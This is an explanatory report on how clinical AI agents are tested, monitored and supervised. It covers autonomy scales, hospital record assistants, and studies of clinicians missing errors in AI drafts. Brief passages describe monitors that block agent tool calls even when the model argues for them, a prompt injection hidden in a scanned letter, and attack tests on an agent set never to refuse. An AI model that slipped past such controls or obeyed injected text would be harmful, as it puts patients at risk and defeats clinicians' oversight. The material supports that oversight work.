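# How clinical AI agents are tested, monitored and supervised in use

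## What a clinical language-model agent is and what it means to assure one

A clinical language-model agent is an AI system, built on a large language model, that takes steps towards a clinical goal. It may search a patient's record, question the patient, draft a visit note or prepare a prescription. Most agents now used in health care handle administrative tasks, but some are already used in diagnosis and treatment, and Utah is testing a plan to let one renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Assurance is the evidence and procedures that justify confidence that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of infusion pumps and heart monitors have supplied assurance for decades, but their methods depend on a product having one job and behaving predictably, while a language-model agent can do many jobs and behave unpredictably.

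### From model to agent

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. By itself, it can only continue the text it is given, one fragment at a time. An agent combines the model with ordinary software that can take actions.

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic that she is nearly out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and asks for a refill. The software passes her message to the model together with a list of tools, such as a record search. The model produces a plan and a request, in a fixed format, for her medication list. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests her latest blood pressure reading and her latest kidney and potassium tests, because lisinopril can disturb kidney function and potassium levels. Her blood pressure is fine, but her last blood test was nineteen months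 ago. The model therefore prepares a one-month refill and an order for a new test, instead of the year's supply it might otherwise have prepared, or it hands the case to a nurse.

*Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting until it finishes the task, escalates it or stops. Escalation means handing a case to a clinician when a set condition is met. A chatbot would only reply to the message it was given. The review *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) adds that memory is optional in such systems. It also describes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not a capability of the agent, which means that a clinic that wants oversight has to build it.

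### How much authority the agent has

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), proposes a five-level scale. The lisinopril request could fall at any level.

| Level | Name | What happens to the lisinopril request |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The agent gathers the medication list, blood pressures and test results on one screen. It recommends nothing. |
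| A1 | Advisory decision support | The agent recommends a renewal, or a blood test first. The clinician writes any order herself. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The agent fills in the order. Nothing reaches the pharmacy until the clinician approves that order for that patient. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The agent sends the renewal itself if the case meets conditions that the clinic fixed beforehand. It escalates the other cases. |
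| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The agent manages the patient's blood pressure over months, ordering tests, changing doses and revising its plan as results arrive. |

Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. Beyond it, the system prepares actions ready for a computer to carry out, and a clinician must give explicit, informed authorization in each case before release. At A1, a bad suggestion has no effect until a clinician opens the ordering screen and types it in, which gives them a chance to notice the mistake. At A2, the clinician can send the same mistake to the pharmacy with one click. Beyond the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, the system may act under conditions that someone approved in advance, perhaps months earlier, without a clinician reviewing the individual case before the order goes out.

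The scale classifies a task and an action within a particular workflow, never a whole product. The same agent could be rated A3 for renewing lisinopril at an unchanged dose and A2 for raising the dose. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argued for a similar arrangement, in which an algorithm acts alone on some cases and plays a supporting role in the rest.

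Other scales draw similar lines. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical step. Sources agree less on whether a system should move to higher levels. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) has four levels for prescribing, places most products on sale at the lower two, and holds that the full value of AI requires progress to the upper two. Liu and Liu consider greater autonomy optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. This difference affects how a clinic interprets its own evidence. A year of safe renewals at A2 reflects the work of both the agent and the clinicians who corrected it, so it supports a move to A3 only if someone kept the uncorrected drafts and judged them separately.

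The level also does not measure danger. An agent that sends appointment reminders unprompted is at A3 but can do little harm, while an A0 summary that omits an allergy could kill a patient. The scoping review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* warns against treating informing, recommending and executing as a universal scale of autonomy or risk.

Risk tiers start from the harm instead. Mohammad et al., in a 2026 comment in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, sort uses of language models into four:

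- **Low risk** covers such things as appointment scheduling and general patient education. Local procedures and human sign-off on material for outsiders suffice.
- **Moderate risk** includes record summaries and drug-interaction warnings, which a clinician must confirm before they enter care.
- **High risk** takes in treatment recommendations, discharge summaries and automated replies to patients about their care plans. These need formal clinical validation and continuous monitoring.
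- **Critical risk** includes autonomous diagnosis and prescribing. The comment strongly discourages routine use without regulatory approval, safety trials, explicit consent arrangements, real-time human override and independent monitoring.

Under this scheme, an A0 summary for the lisinopril patient is a moderate risk and an A3 renewal is a critical one. The tiers are based on the authors' judgement of potential harm, without formal scoring. The top tier includes training on real patient data, where much of the concern is privacy, and it doesn't distinguish between renewing a long-established blood-pressure tablet and starting a dangerous new drug. Still, a clinic needs some kind of risk tier alongside the A0 to A4 scale, which defines who approves an action but not how bad a mistake would be. The tier has to be assigned to the use, because identical outputs may be appropriate in one setting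 and unacceptable in another, as *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* observes of intensive care.

### Why assurance for fixed software fits badly

A device maker traditionally starts with an intended use, works out what could go wrong in that use, reduces those risks and then monitors what remains. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine*, call this a "forward-walking" approach and argue that, for language models, it clashes with the requirement in European device law to state an intended use. One model can summarise a chart, translate a leaflet and suggest a dose, and testing its summaries does not show how well it suggests doses.

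Outputs also vary. At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and the software commonly picks one at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A correct answer in testing shows that the model can answer correctly, but the risk of a wrong answer on another run has to be estimated statistically. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework*, a 2025 preprint, describes the difficulty of quantifying such risks as a threat to regulatory evaluation as a whole.

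An agent's errors can compound over many steps. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the whole run has only about an 82% chance of being correct. Real errors are seldom independent, but agents do fall short in tests of long tasks. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites PhysicianBench, a set of 100 multistep tasks in electronic health records, on which the best system succeeded 46% of the time. Newer models will probably do better. Agents can also complete a task without doing it well. In PatientAgentBench, they completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored between 32% and 88% on the quality of triage, the judgement of how urgently a patient needs care.

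An agent's run can end badly even when no single step is wrong. Liu and Liu imagine a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test falls due. The agent postpones the test briefly, continues the approved dose, reports truthfully that the last result was in range, and closes the task. If closing the task removes the only reminder, the patient keeps taking a hazardous drug without anyone monitoring its effects. Checking each of the four actions separately might not reveal the problem.

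When a vendor replaces the model that a clinic rents, the clinic's earlier test results describe a system no longer in use. Drift is a change in a system's performance over time because the model, the data or the clinical setting has changed. It can happen without a software update, for example when a laboratory starts reporting potassium in a new format or the clinic takes on sicker patients.

### The five parts of assurance

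Assurance for an agent has to continue as long as the agent is in use. It consists of a compliance architecture, release gates, monitoring, human review and accountability.

The compliance architecture is the technical and contractual design that keeps the system within privacy, security and medical law. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* describes a design in which every tool has a scope (read, write or escalate) and a minimum level of authorization, every agent has a fixed list of tools, and a filter checks each call before it runs. The filter rejects any call outside the agent's permissions, even if the model generates a persuasive argument for it. In the lisinopril clinic, an agent at A2 would have a tool for drafting orders but none for sending them.

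The design also produces the audit log, which records what the system read, produced and did, and what the clinician then decided. Hospital software has long logged who opened which record and when. An agent's log must preserve the sequence of steps, and because those steps run faster than anyone can watch, Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that the log itself becomes the means of supervision. They also think that health software already has much of the capability this requires, but both work for companies that sell such software and so have an interest in that conclusion.

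A release gate is a test with a stated pass mark that a system must meet before release or before it receives more authority. *Accountability for large language models in health care* argues that delegation should be "earned" through evidence that is proportionate to the clinical stakes and comes from the setting of intended use, and that examination-style tests alone are not enough. The number of cases also matters. If a system handles 300 renewals without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of cases). At that upper limit, a service that handles 20,000 renewals a year would make about 200 serious errors.

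Monitoring is meant to detect drift and problems the gate missed. Comparing the agent with its own past performance can miss a defect that was present from the start, so Liu and Liu recommend an outside reference for high-consequence agents, where feasible a similar group of patients managed by humans. They also want safety checks to run outside the agent, so that detecting its failures doesn't depend on the agent alone.

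Human review comes in two main forms. In prior review, often called "human in the loop", a clinician examines and approves each output before it takes effect. In later review, a clinician checks all or a sample of outputs after they take effect. Later review is a form of "human on the loop" oversight, which AMIA's *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* defines as the AI acting independently while a human supervises and intervenes if needed.

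Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare the human on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. They worry that this arrangement relies on the agent to recognise difficult cases and escalate them, and that AI is much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at passing medical exams. Reviewing a random sample afterwards doesn't rely on the agent to escalate, but it can miss rare errors. If 2 of 2,000 prescription renewals are dangerous and a pharmacist checks 100 at random, she will miss both about nine times in ten. If she does find one, the patient may already have taken the drug.

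Prior review looks safer, but it is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A doctor who has approved two hundred correct lisinopril orders may only glance at the next one, and the audit log will show the same approval whether or not she checked it carefully. *Accountability for large language models in health care* therefore requires that clinicians have the time, authority and workflow support to question and reject what the model produces. Utah's draft law, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), likewise ties meaningful review to "the specific output for the specific individual". Since attention is limited, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* would concentrate review before high-consequence or irreversible actions, for which a nominal sign-off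 at the end comes too late.

Assigning accountability means deciding who must explain a failure, investigate it, tell the people affected and put things right. Vendors, hospitals and clinical services should divide these duties before deployment, when no injury has yet given any of them a reason to deny responsibility. They can record the division in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined place. Liu and Liu propose that developers supply the evidence about the model and health systems own the safety case for each deployment, because supervision and rescue depend on local arrangements.

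Several outside bodies are also involved. Device regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decide which systems need clearance as medical devices. Privacy authorities enforce rules on the use of patient data, and hospital accreditors examine how a hospital runs the tools it has bought. Licensing boards control who may practise, and a model bill described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) would have states extend licensing to companies that deliver care through AI. Courts decide who pays after an injury. In the absence of federal regulation, professional and industry groups have issued their own guidance on agents, Vaidya reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026). *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds no clear answer in existing governance frameworks to how human oversight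 should change as autonomy grows, the most pressing question raised by the A0 to A4 scale.

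## Assistants inside the patient record: two hospital deployments

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, and Stanford Medicine in California have each built an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about a patient from inside the electronic health record. Both hospitals use record software from the American company Epic. Neither chat assistant places orders, so a mistake reaches the patient only if a clinician acts on it. The published evidence comes from the teams that built the assistants, who had an interest in a good result. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the Brussels system, and *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's, which is called ChatEHR. The Stanford team also argues in its paper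 that hospitals should build such tools instead of buying them.

### From the question to the answer

A doctor about to see a 70-year-old woman might type, "Has she ever had a blood clot, and is she still taking a blood thinner?"

When a doctor who is logged in to Epic opens the assistant in Brussels, Epic issues an access token, a temporary digital pass that covers one patient and reflects the doctor's role. The assistant can fetch only what the doctor could have opened by hand. ChatEHR likewise inherits the doctor's credentials and the identity of the patient on screen, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), an account by the engineers on the website of the university's AI institute. An instruction hidden in a scanned letter cannot get the Brussels model into another patient's chart, because the token doesn't cover that chart. The token does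 not prevent a doctor from opening a record without a legitimate reason, a problem that existed long before language models.

The software then fetches the woman's records. The Brussels assistant always receives her allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunizations, with the date each was recorded. It also receives as many as 20 signed notes and reports, up to a limit of 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words. It can also draw on the ten most recent discharge letters, consultations and imaging reports from other Brussels providers. A clot in 2009 could easily fall outside those limits. ChatEHR instead lets the doctor choose the sources and the time range from a menu, so it would miss the clot if the doctor selected only the last two years. It can process a record of up to 20 million tokens (fragments of words) by splitting it into pieces and working on them in parallel.

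Saint-Luc runs Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own server, and the core system needs no internet connection. At Stanford, a router chooses among models from several vendors and sends every request through a gateway that the hospital hosts. Stanford authorizes and records all model calls at this gateway.

In Brussels, no outside model vendor receives the notes, so none can keep them. At Stanford, each vendor's contract determines what it may keep, but neither Stanford HAI nor Shah and colleagues publish the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether any vendor deletes the doctor's question and the attached notes at once or stores them for a month.

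Stanford keeps its own logs of the selected sources and dates, every question and answer, and any rating the doctor gave. Saint-Luc relies on Epic's audit log to track access to records, and also logs which model version produced each response. Griot and colleagues write that no patient data persist beyond the session. Yet the interface shows a panel of past conversations, and the team later sorted 14,910 of them by topic, so some text evidently persists. In the pilot, the team classified only the doctor's first message and an automatically generated title to protect patients' anonymity, which meant they could not check the answers.

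Finally, the doctor reads the reply, which in Brussels comes with a list of the documents consulted and links that open them inside Epic. The list helps him check the reply, but a listed document may not support the particular sentence he doubts. When Shah and colleagues wrote, ChatEHR's automatic citations, which would link each fact to its place in the record, were planned but not yet available. A Stanford doctor who doubted an answer therefore had to do the chart search that the tool was meant to spare him.

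### What HIPAA and GDPR require

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to hospitals and to their "business associates", the companies that handle identifiable health information for them. A cloud company that runs a model on patient notes is a business associate. Before sharing any notes, the hospital needs a written contract with the company. The contract must limit what the company may do with the notes and require it to protect them, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same terms and, where feasible, return or destroy the information when the contract ends. HIPAA sets no retention period for a model vendor's copies, so the contract must set one. Arnett, the editor of the hospital-technology magazine *24×7*, passes on a radiologist's questions for vendors: whether they retain patient data or train on it, and whether the hospital can keep the model version fixed, test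 an update or reverse it.

HIPAA's security rule separately requires a risk analysis, access controls, and a means of recording activity in systems that hold health information. ChatEHR uses its inherited login to control access and its logging gateway to record activity. HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule exempts disclosures to a clinician for treatment, which makes it easier to defend a system built to read a patient's whole history.

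The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data and forbids processing health data unless a listed exception applies. For ordinary treatment, hospitals usually rely on the exception for providing care rather than the one for consent. They must use the data for a stated purpose, use no more than that purpose requires, and keep the data no longer than necessary. High-risk processing requires a data protection impact assessment beforehand, which Saint-Luc completed with its data protection officer. Under the GDPR too, an outside company running the model would need a contract, and sending the notes outside Europe would need a further legal basis.

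Griot and colleagues present the access token as strict data minimization, since the assistant sees nothing the doctor couldn't see. That description is generous, because the software supplies the woman's immunizations every time. The doctor may be entitled to see them, but a question about blood clots doesn't need them. The limits on documents come closer to minimization, although the team attributes them to the model's capacity and the load on the regional network. Privacy conflicts with completeness here, because an answer may wrongly omit any record that is withheld.

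Medical device law was involved as well as privacy law. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian medicines agency that the assistant was a medical device made for in-house use.

### On-premises hosting and the contracted cloud

Saint-Luc chose to own its servers, though GDPR doesn't require it. The hospital therefore doesn't have to rely on a model vendor, send data abroad or risk someone else suddenly changing the model. One part of the system uses Microsoft's cloud, which holds the hospital's procedures and guidelines. Griot and colleagues state that no patient data go there, which is true only if the searches, as well as the documents, contain none.

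The server cost $400,000, though the hospital also uses it for research and for coding diagnoses. Griot and colleagues estimate that a smaller model, adequate for many summaries and searches, could run on hardware costing under $50,000. Stanford pays its model vendors about $1,500 a month for the chat interface, or 16 cents a question. Staff are the larger expense in either case. STAT (2026) reported that three full-time employees built and maintain ChatEHR, but they work in an IT department of 900 people. For a hospital without such a department, the contracted cloud may be the only realistic option. It may even be safer, since a hospital that hosts its own model must also defend the server.

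Stanford's arrangement lies between the two extremes. Vendors supply the models, while the hospital controls the retrieval of records, the instructions to the model and the logs. It can switch to another vendor's model and keep the rest. Hospitals can now buy more of the system ready-made. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced connections that let clinicians question patient records from within ChatGPT for Healthcare. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) and Broderick's *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records* (2026) both covered the launch. Boston Children's Hospital had built its own chatbot on Microsoft's cloud with OpenAI's models, but Arnett found that it was starting to adopt OpenAI's healthcare product because a partnership seemed likely to make better use of its resources.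 A hospital that lets a vendor run more of the system depends more on that vendor's evidence for assurance.

### Tests before release

Before its pilot of the chat window ended, Stanford's team compared three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every question. With each version, they asked the model five questions about each of ten patient records, and a physician scored the 150 answers as good, partial or wrong. The winning version instructs the model to use only facts in the patient's notes and to say when the answer isn't there. The test was small, and its questions concerned diagnosis, the interpretation of findings and treatment plans, whereas clinicians using the tool mostly asked for summaries and facts from the chart.

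The pilot grew from 15 users in January 2025 to 150 in June. The team then measured errors in 447 summaries written in July and took the results to the hospital's executives, who approved a general release in August. The review was serious, but it was not a release gate, because Shah and colleagues mention no error rate that would have stopped the release.

Saint-Luc prepared by holding workshops with doctors, a one-hour review of the application by physicians from several specialties, and a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians. The hospital has a fuller procedure for changing the model. Staff first test the new model on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and on the hospital's own standard tasks. Selected physicians then use it in practice for a fixed period, after which the hospital releases or rejects it. Griot and colleagues give no pass mark for this procedure either.

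The Brussels pilot began with a brief training session. Stanford requires users to watch a video that teaches them how to phrase questions and stresses that they must verify answers before making decisions. Of 114 survey respondents, 99 felt that the video had prepared them, but this measures satisfaction and is weak evidence of whether they went on to verify answers.

### How Stanford counted errors

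Shah and colleagues found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary in July 2025. After the release, they examined a tenth of the conversations held between September 9 and December 1 and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims across 719 summaries. This average included 0.73 hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. If the sample was typical, ChatEHR wrote about 7,100 summaries in those twelve weeks, containing about 16,500 unsupported claims.

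To count errors, software split each summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters, then found up to 200 passages in the record that most resembled each passage of the summary. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the record supported the facts in the summary and sorted those it didn't support into the two kinds of error. This method is cheap enough to repeat every month, unlike review by a panel of doctors. But it may wrongly mark a true statement as a hallucination if the search misses the supporting passage, and Shah and colleagues don't report how often clinicians agreed with its judgments. They also had Gemini rate the harm each summary could do, on a scale from none to death, but published the error counts without those ratings, so a reader can't tell whether 2.33 errors means misdated visits or wrong doses. A manual review found mostly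 confused sequences of events, wrong numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person and misread care plans, any of which could be trivial or serious.

The method also doesn't count omissions, which is a large gap. If the summary leaves out the woman's blood clot, every remaining sentence may still match the record. Stanford University (2026) described a separate pilot of a different tool, in which doctors received AI-written hospital summaries and reported the mistakes they noticed. Omissions were the most common. Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* gives the results for 100 summaries: omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. These figures can't be compared directly with ChatEHR's, because the tools differ and the doctors recorded whether a summary had each kind of error, not how many.

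Saint-Luc has not measured its assistant's error rate. It relied on doctors to rate answers, and in the pilot they rated 47 of 815. When they gave a reason for a bad rating, the most common one was an omission. They reported only one hallucination, a statement that the team was considering palliative care. Nobody had written that in the record, but the doctor who reported it said it was true.

Good ratings were not reliable either. One doctor gave a thumbs-up to an answer while noting an error in its account of an eye operation. The surgeon had performed two procedures on two different muscles, but the answer said both were on the same muscle. After the hospital-wide release, doctors rated fewer than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues conclude that voluntary ratings are not enough for monitoring and suggest sampling conversations or having a second model look for unsafe answers. *Towards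 Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) likewise says that complaints and other reactive signals are unlikely to be enough.

### Adding automated tasks

ChatEHR also runs "automations", fixed instructions that the software applies to many patients' records without anyone typing a question. By July 2026, automations and other programmatic uses made up 60% of all use, according to the Shah Lab's web page, *ChatEHR*. Most of the seven automations pick out patients for staff to consider for services such as hospice care, so these automations go beyond informing (A0) towards advising (A1).

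A fixed task is easier to test than open-ended chat. For each new automation, the team and clinical experts assemble real records with the correct answers and test the model on them. They repeat the test whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the model. They also periodically re-extract some of the same records to catch changes in the data or in how staff write notes. The hospital's wider rules for AI require a risk tier, an assessment of usefulness and fairness, and sometimes an ethics review. The finance department estimates the value of each proposal.

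The early trials showed why each task needs its own test. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, two-thirds of the summaries prepared before visits were usable, but only one in eight of the team's shift summaries for nurses was usable.

Clinicians mark whether they agree with a running automation's suggestions, and they agreed with 81% of those for hospice care. But they judge only the patients the software selects, between 10 and 40 from about 600 charts screened. If it misses a suitable patient, no one is prompted to disagree, and only the test set could reveal the error. One automation, which Stanford University (2025) announced with the original pilot, assesses whether patients can move to a unit at the affiliated Sequoia Hospital. It supports about 1,700 transfers a year, but Shah and colleagues have no performance figure for it because it went into service before they consistently collected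 feedback.

An open chat window has no such list of correct answers. The team sorts the logs by task and looks for tasks with many errors. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring by capability instead of by task.

### What the adoption figures leave out

Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used the Brussels assistant, 561 of them at least weekly. ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026. These figures show that clinicians find the tools convenient, but not that the answers are accurate, since use would be just as high if busy doctors had stopped checking them. Shah and colleagues warn that checking may decline as users grow accustomed to the tool. Wider use also exposes more patients to any remaining errors.

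Neither team measured patient outcomes. Stanford's best evidence of benefit is an anecdote. A pathologist had run almost 70 stains on a biopsy without identifying the tumour, and ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital that led to the answer. Equally striking cases of harm may have gone unnoticed. The estimate that the chat window saves $2.2 million a year is even weaker evidence, because it assumes that each question saves ten minutes. In the separate pilot of hospital summaries, doctors believed they had saved more than ten minutes each time, but the pilot did not show large savings.

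Use can also extend beyond the intended task, since a doctor can move the assistant from A0 to A1 by asking a different question. Users sought possible diagnoses in a quarter of the conversations in the Brussels pilot, and help with clinical decisions in 11% of those after release.

### Controls in software and controls on paper

The access token is a run-time control, meaning that software checks each request as it happens and refuses any that break a rule. The instruction to verify answers is a policy, which works only if people follow it. ChatEHR's system prompt works more like a policy, though it is easy to mistake for a run-time control. It instructs the model not to invent facts, but the model still produced 0.73 hallucinations per summary.

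For *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), Kahani, Barati and Addae built a monitor that reviews each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. The monitor labels the kinds of data involved and the purpose, then checks four GDPR rules: consent where the purpose depends on it, use only for declared purposes, no unnecessary data, and no disclosure after a valid request for erasure. It allows the call, removes the excess data or blocks the call, and records the decision. Unlike a filter that examines one message at a time, it tracks the whole session, so it could let an agent read the woman's notes for treatment but stop it from passing them to a research project she never agreed to.

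Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor in a laboratory, using an agent they had deliberately set up never to refuse. In their medical test case, the agent without the monitor collected unnecessary data in 70% of one set of attacks and in all of another. With the monitor and perfect labels, no violation got through, but that result follows almost by definition. When they made the labelling miss a tenth of the data categories, up to 12% of violations in the medical case got through, and when it missed half, up to 48% did. Labelling would probably be the weak point in a hospital, because clinical notes are full of abbreviations and misspellings.

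*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from privacy to clinical rules. It describes a separate layer that checks each action an agent proposes against the hospital's written policies, then approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or escalates it. The layer also requires a source for every claim. The team has demonstrated it on old records, not in live care. The layer can establish that a source exists, but deciding whether a long, untidy note supports the claim takes judgement, and the layer escalates uncertain cases.

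Software cannot enforce some duties. Kahani and colleagues say their monitor cannot cover impact assessments and breach notices. Nor can a gateway enforce a vendor's promise to delete patient notes once the text has left the hospital. Saint-Luc avoids the need for such a promise by running the model itself. Verification by doctors also depends on policy, but hospitals can at least observe it. Shah and colleagues propose tracking how often users open the source documents. Saint-Luc's assistant already links to these documents, so the hospital could start by counting clicks.

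## Drafted messages and visit notes: whether clinicians catch the errors

The hospitals in Brussels and Stanford can tell doctors to verify an answer, but the software doesn't require verification before it continues. Language models are more widely used to draft replies to patients' messages and to write up recorded visits. Both uses fit level A2, so a clinician has to approve each draft. Their safety depends on how many errors the drafts contain and how many of those the clinician catches. Researchers have often counted the errors in drafts but have seldom measured how many of them clinicians catch.

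### From draft to signature

Suppose a mother writes through her clinic's patient portal that her son is vomiting and unusually thirsty. The record software passes her message and parts of his record to a language model, which drafts a reply. The doctor sees the draft with the message and can send it unchanged, edit it or write her own.

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a visit through a phone or computer and turns the conversation into text. A language model then rewrites the text as a note with headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor reads the draft, which she can compare with her memory of the visit, then corrects and signs it. Other clinicians will then treat the signed note as her own account.

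Some errors are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language clinic whose AI scribe transcribed the name of the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient "reports no fun". The scribe also added advice to continue chemotherapy to a cardiology note after a patient had talked about cancer care. The second error is more dangerous because it reads like something a doctor would write.

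### Planted errors in patient messages

A simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory recruited 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 AI-generated replies to common patient questions, and four of the replies contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

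In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one physician caught them all. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

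The sample was small, and the physicians may have taken less care with fictitious patients than they would with their own. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and physicians would have less reason to stay alert in a clinic if errors were rarer there.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that shows how trust in a reliable tool can build up. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Rating an image is a different task from checking a letter, so these percentages don't apply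 to drafts, but the same bias toward accepting the tool's suggestions probably does.

In live use, clinicians often discard or edit the messages that software drafts for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined audit logs for 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption in live pilots, and that nearly every draft needed editing. These findings are only weak evidence that clinicians catch errors, because a doctor who discards a draft for being long-winded might still fail to notice one that misses a blood clot.

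### Error rates in visit notes

According to a vendor's web page, 5.3% of notes had an error that carried a serious or imminent risk. The figure comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The team asked each physician to assess 20 of their own drafts, but most assessed fewer, so the results cover 356 notes.

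The physicians found omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. An accidental inclusion is something said during the visit that the scribe misreported or attributed to the wrong person. The physicians also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One gave the wrong dose of a drug, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

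The figure therefore describes drafts before correction, not the signed record. The physicians did not check the drafts against recordings, so the true rate may be higher: a physician who overlooked an error when reading the draft could overlook it again in the survey.

The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes from the pilot. Physicians left 14.9% of them unchanged, and the typical note had 9% of its words changed. Taylor and colleagues don't match these data to the quality ratings, so we can't tell whether physicians corrected the 19 dangerous drafts. An unedited note may have needed no correction, since 68% of the assessed drafts raised no concerns, and a heavily edited note may still contain an error. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians also rewrite notes to suit their specialty's conventions and to withstand scrutiny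 from billing staff and lawyers.

Voluntary reports give even less idea of the error rate. For *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 50,123 visits at which 470 physicians used a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. Only 55 of the physicians left written comments, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467. Medication errors were the largest group of safety-related comments, at 18.5%. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signs that problems exist and don't try to estimate how common the problems are, since a physician may correct an error without reporting it. A randomized trial of two scribes, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, also relied on what clinicians noticed. The clinicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

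*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared notes with what people had said. The researchers put 142 consultations, either scripted or recorded for research, through three commercial scribes. Language models searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each finding. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples of the surviving findings and upheld 32 of 33 in total. One note halved a dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording. That error could lead a hospital to withhold a needed drug. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

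None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would have supplied names and dates. The rate falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded. The lead author works for Composo, which evaluates AI systems and so has an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. Composo had no scribe in the test.

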